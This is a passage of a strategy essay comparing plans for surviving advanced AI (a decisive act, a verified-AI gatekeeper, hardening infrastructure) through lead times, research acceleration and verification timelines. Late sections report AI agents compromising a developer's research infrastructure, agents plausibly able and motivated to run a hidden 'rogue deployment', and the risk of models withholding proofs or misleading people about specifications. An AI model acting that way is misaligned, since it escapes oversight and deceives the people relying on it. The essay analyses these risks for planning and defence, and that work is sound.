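| What safety costs in capability | Everything the task doesn't need, and every improvement that nobody can explain | Every use that nobody can specify and prove | Nothing, though verified programs may run a little slower |
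| Which clock it races | The next developer's progress towards a lethal AGI | Growing dependence on unrestricted AI | Attackers' access to equally good models |
| What is left if it comes late | Some research on safer designs | Tools for modelling and proof | Every defence installed by then |

### What the lead pays for

A project that plans a decisive act has two jobs to finish before a rival builds something lethal. It must make its AI safe, which takes *S* months, and then develop and use the decisive technology, which takes *D* months. Its lead over the nearest rival gives it *L* months. If the task needs a less capable AI than a lethal one, the project also gains *H* months, the time developers take to get from the lower level of ability to the higher. The plan works only if:

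*S* + *D* ≤ *L* + *H*

A narrow task increases *H*. It probably also reduces *S*, because the developers have fewer capabilities to align. Suppose a project has a three-month lead and needs six months to develop its technology. If the task requires an AI as capable as a lethal one, *H* is zero and the project runs out of time even if it does no safety work. If an easier task raises *H* to 12 months, the project has nine months for safety work.

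A narrow task can make up for a short lead, but only if such a task exists. Yudkowsky himself argued in *AGI Ruin* that any AI able to end the danger is itself dangerous. That would put *H* close to zero, and the lead would have to provide all the time the plan needs.

This is why MIRI wanted a careful, operationally adequate project to also be far enough ahead to spend substantial time on safety. It also warned that most approaches to AGI could not be aligned afterwards "without long, multi-year delays". If the safety work takes two years and the technology takes six months, *L* and *H* must add up to at least 30 months.

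Today's leading models are the kind of design MIRI was worried about, because developers train them by gradient descent and cannot fully explain how they work. MIRI offered no evidence for the length of the delay, so two years is only a guess at what it meant. But the delays that developers have accepted are far shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after discovering that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI used the time to secure its systems and improve its monitoring, while some other research continued.

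### Leads in 2026

No developer appears to have a lead close to 30 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far models that anyone can download trail the best proprietary ones. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index to when the open-weight model came out. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out in November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

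These gaps are typical. Raschka found lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla gives the same figure for Chinese models, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

The leading American companies are even closer to one another. Among models released by late April 2026, Epoch AI scores OpenAI's best at 159, Google DeepMind's at 157, Anthropic's at 156 and Meta's at 155. The four-month lag of the open-weight models corresponds to eight points on the same index, so the four points between OpenAI and Meta would amount to about two months. The margins of error are wide enough that even the order is uncertain.

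A project's real lead could be longer than its public one, because companies delay releasing their best models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic revealed on 4 December that it had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November. The November model scores well above the best model Anthropic sells. But two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had disclosed its own unreleased model from November. When every company hides its best work, one may be six months ahead without knowing it, and would then be afraid to use that lead for safety.

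Chips protect a leader less than one might expect. 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic's chief architect said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 10,000 H100s running at half speed could do that in under eight months. A rival would need more chips for the experiments that precede training, but many companies have far more than 10,000. The lead must therefore come largely from knowing how to use the chips, and rivals can steal that knowledge or discover it themselves.

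The project also has many rivals. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. A decisive act requires a lead over whichever rival turns out to be fastest, not just over most of them.

### Could a small lead grow?

A company that uses AI to speed up its own research might get further ahead of its competitors. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, had unusual access to study this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR draws cautious conclusions, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to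 The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but the study was not a controlled experiment.

If the leader alone moved at 1.9 times the old rate, it would gain almost 11 months' worth of ordinary progress on its rivals every year. Starting three months ahead, it would need about two and a half years to build a 30-month lead. This is the most hopeful case for a decisive act, and it requires that rivals have no similar tools during that time.

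Leads probably won't grow as AI speeds up research, since a model only three months behind the best can speed up research too. If everyone moves at 1.9 times the old rate, a lead that used to take three months to close takes only about seven weeks. General acceleration would help the project only if safety work sped up at least as much. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. If AI made that work ten times as fast, a two-year delay would shrink to about ten weeks, roughly the lag of the best open-weight model at its release. But OpenAI also concedes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems may be harder to monitor.

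### Why a developer might refuse a gatekeeper

The gatekeeper plan doesn't require any developer to be ahead. It requires verified AI to be useful enough that all the leading developers will give up unverified AI. ARIA's first target was for verified AI to deliver only 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

Most of the remaining 95% comes from work that nobody knows how to specify. An electricity company could still buy a controller with a proof about the voltage on its lines. Its staff could not ask the same AI to summarise a contract, calm an angry customer or suggest why a transformer keeps failing, because nobody can define a good answer mathematically. The company would therefore be tempted to buy from a developer who had not adopted the gatekeeper.

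Developers would also lose much of their own use of AI. The Rundown AI reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team to have the best agents for three months. Some of the agents' work, such as rewriting a program to run faster, could come with a proof, but choosing the next experiment could not. If unrestricted agents really make research 1.9 times as fast, a company that was alone in giving them up would be behind by nearly a year of ordinary progress after one year, which is more than any lead Raschka or Epoch AI measured.

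A developer could therefore believe that unrestricted AI is dangerous and still refuse to be the first to hold back. ARIA's two-player model gives the same result. In that model, restraint lasts only a limited number of years, even when both sides start by choosing it.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that a company can restrict part of its work and barely reduce its total use of computing power. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability under the company's safety framework. OpenAI then required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning and related experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The computing power used for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total dropped by only about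 2%.

This is encouraging in one way, because the restriction did the company little harm and managers had less reason to resist it. But it also didn't slow the researchers much, because they moved to systems with fewer restrictions. If a gatekeeper covered every powerful system, they would have nowhere to move, and the loss would be much closer to the full value of the work the gatekeeper stopped.

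The leading companies are discussing something weaker. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that each laboratory would promise not to cross until its ability to understand and monitor its AI reached a particular milestone. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

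A limit on pretraining loss doesn't restrict the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so a developer could comply and still make a model much more capable in that second stage. The proposal also relies on monitoring rather than the proof a gatekeeper would require. It is still hard to get adopted for the same reason, because a laboratory that stops at the limit loses ground to any that doesn't. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's chief executive has called for coordination on pacing. It also says the company will let outside evaluators verify its safety practices, which would make a commitment on pacing easier to believe.

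### The same models for attackers and defenders

Defenders can harden infrastructure without giving up any capability. A checker accepts a valid proof whoever found it, so they can use the most capable model available, even one that nobody would trust to run a power station. They can also use it to find and repair flaws without any proof. In November 2026 OpenAI announced on its *Research* page that an automated system had found and confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and written patches for them. Each flaw would have let someone with a limited account on a computer gain greater control of that computer.

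Attackers can use strong models too. Some will buy access to a leading model and try to get past its safeguards. Others can wait for a downloadable model of similar ability and remove the safeguards on their own computers. By Raschka's figures, that wait is usually two to six months, although models that match on a general index may differ in hacking ability.

The wait gives defenders who get a new model on its first day a head start, but they have to install their fixes before it ends. If a power company can restart a piece of equipment only once a year, the chance that the restart falls within a 93-day head start is about 25%. Even with 177 days, the chance is under 50%. A developer could improve these odds by letting defenders use a new model for several months before releasing it, and Anthropic's three unreleased models suggest that there is often time for this.

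People also have to review fixes before anyone installs them. If the maintainers of Linux spent two hours reviewing each of the 948 patches, the review would take about 47 weeks of full-time work for one person. Linux has enough maintainers to manage that, but a small project with one volunteer could not. Some operators would still not install the reviewed patches, since there is already a backlog of patches waiting to be installed.

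Patching never ends, because each new model may find flaws that the last one missed. A verified component needs no new patches for the flaws its proof excludes. It is also useful even if it is installed late. If a power company installs its verified gateway in 2030, two years after the first serious attacks, the gateway still stops the attacks it was designed for from then on. By contrast, a project that completes its decisive AI two years after a rival has built a lethal one is too late to benefit from it.

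### How ARIA changed course

ARIA moved from the gatekeeper design to hardening, more for reasons of time than of mathematics. In early 2024 it expected to need its own AI, and set aside £18 million for a team to train existing models further until they could write world models and find proofs well enough for the gatekeeper design.

By November 2025, applications for the job were about to close. Dalrymple recalled in the interview with ARIA that he told two colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible. The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards, and the money went to tools for modelling and proof.

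His main reason was that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected for its date. METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He saw this as a trend across four or five models. Claude carried out the zlib port a few months later with no special training for proofs, which suggests that he was right to expect the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help.

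ARIA then dropped its planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids. That part of the programme was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering access to AI than general-purpose chat. It rested on the hypothesis that high-risk "dual-use" AI, which has both peaceful and dangerous uses, might not become openly available. In an update on the programme, ARIA concluded that progress since then had falsified this hypothesis.

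The gatekeeper depended heavily on that assumption. A laboratory can put its own AI behind a gatekeeper, but this gives little protection from a terrorist who can get equally dangerous help from another model. The restricted AI also looks worse to customers when they can download an unrestricted one. Since open-weight models now trail the best proprietary ones by about three months, a gatekeeper at the leading laboratories might delay access to a dangerous ability by only about that long.

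Dalrymple preferred cybersecurity partly because he had come to expect AI to change society sooner, so the programme had to make a difference sooner. Engineers can test software in days, whereas testing a change to a power grid takes far longer. His leading idea was a verified firewall for connections that once ran over dedicated wires and now cross the open internet, including those used by water systems and air traffic control. The eight cybersecurity projects now receive £22 million of the programme's £59 million.

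Under the new plan, Dalrymple wants AI companies to use ARIA's free tools in training, because a proof checker gives feedback that a model can't easily game. Models trained this way should be better at writing verified software. As a side effect, they may also be better at reasoning in general, which could add to the faster progress in general AI that made ARIA change its plan.

The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann is still considering whether to hold another call for applications before then. Stopping the machine-learning work was a sensible response to the evidence, because a team that spent two years on a specialised model would probably have finished behind the general models. But stopping it also meant giving up the part of the plan that was supposed to persuade rivals to restrict their AI.

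### How much time people expect

In its 2017 strategy, MIRI gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. It thought alignment might need a major research effort lasting several years, which would have fitted comfortably into the 18 years before then.

OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it reported that, by its own measurements, it had met an earlier goal on time. That goal was an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Meeting it makes the 2028 goal more credible. An automated researcher would not necessarily be an AGI, but it could bring one closer. A two-year safety effort that began today would end nine months after OpenAI's target date.

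Forecasts based on trends give similar dates. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long a person would take. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimates that this length had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer increase their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly, but still says the trend suggests AGI in about three years. Epoch AI likewise found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

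These dates are only approximate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Three companies, three accounts

Much depends on whether AI is already speeding up AI research, and the companies that should know best gave different answers in late 2026.

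OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23% in March. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Results vary greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 75% failure rate on the complex code that runs finished models.

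Anthropic measured the share of its research that Claude led, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while people supervised. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, weighted by the time people would spend on each task. Claude provided some of the underlying ratings. Outsiders have reason to be careful with a company's figures about itself, and METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a small survey about the use of its models. METR thought the answers provided little evidence of the overall risk.

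Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in an interview that The News International covered a month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the share of work AI does is not a measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would take 74% as long, and progress would be at most 1.35 times as fast. That is below METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic. If METR is right, AI must also save a lot of time on the work that people still lead, or something else, such as more chips, must explain some of the acceleration. A company short of chips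 could have AI write all its code and still progress no faster.

The difference matters to anyone planning defences. Work that would have taken AI developers five years at the old pace would take 2.6 years at METR's central estimate, with a range of 1.8 to 3.3 years. At Google DeepMind's October estimate, it would still take about five years.

### How much time the work needs

AI has changed the time needed for proofs more than anything else in the hardening plan. People took about 27 person-years to verify seL4, and AI may soon do work of that kind in weeks. But the proof is only one stage. Imagine a new control program for a water company, with these rough times for each stage:

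- three months to agree on what the program must do;
- 24 months to write it and prove it correct by hand;
- 12 months for testing and for regulators to approve it;
- 12 months to install it at every site.

The whole job takes 51 months. If AI makes the second stage a hundred times as fast, that stage takes about a week, but the whole job still takes just over 27 months. If the company started in January 2027, it would finish in April 2029, a year after OpenAI's target. Making the AI faster still would save at most another week.

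Replacing old equipment is slower still. An operator that steadily replaces its equipment over 20 years replaces 5% a year. It would have replaced about 6% by March 2028 and about 20% by the end of 2030. Improvements in proof alone won't speed this up, so it makes sense to protect old equipment with a verified gateway instead of waiting to replace it.

Defenders with little time should choose software they can update quickly, such as the code on phones. A manufacturer can send a new program to millions of phones within weeks, and one of ARIA's projects covers code on Android devices. A hospital's scanners may matter more to its patients, but if each change needs new approval, the scanners will probably still be running the old code in 2028.

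The gatekeeper plan needs all this and an agreement between rivals. The hardware that could show rivals whether others were keeping to the agreement is probably more than five years away. MIRI's plan needs no regulator's approval and no new equipment for the public, so in principle it could be the fastest of the three once the project had a safe AI. But making the AI safe takes time, and the project would have to do it before its rivals caught up.

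### Will the models stay steerable?

A later date for AGI gives defenders more time only if the AI they rely on keeps doing what they ask. Ammann lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, but an uncooperative AI could still withhold valid ones or mislead people about specifications.

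There is already some reason for concern. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without any human knowing. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure. Neither of these means that people can no longer steer these models, which do a lot of useful work every day. But both come from 2026, and people expect much more capable models by 2030.

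AI can therefore help with hardening from the time models become good enough at proofs until people can no longer steer them, if that happens. The zlib port suggests that this period began around early 2026. If models stay steerable through 2030, the water company could complete its 27-month job and have time to start another. If they become unreliable at the end of 2028, the company would have finished the proof but not the installation. It could still finish installing the program without AI if its engineers understood the specification well enough.
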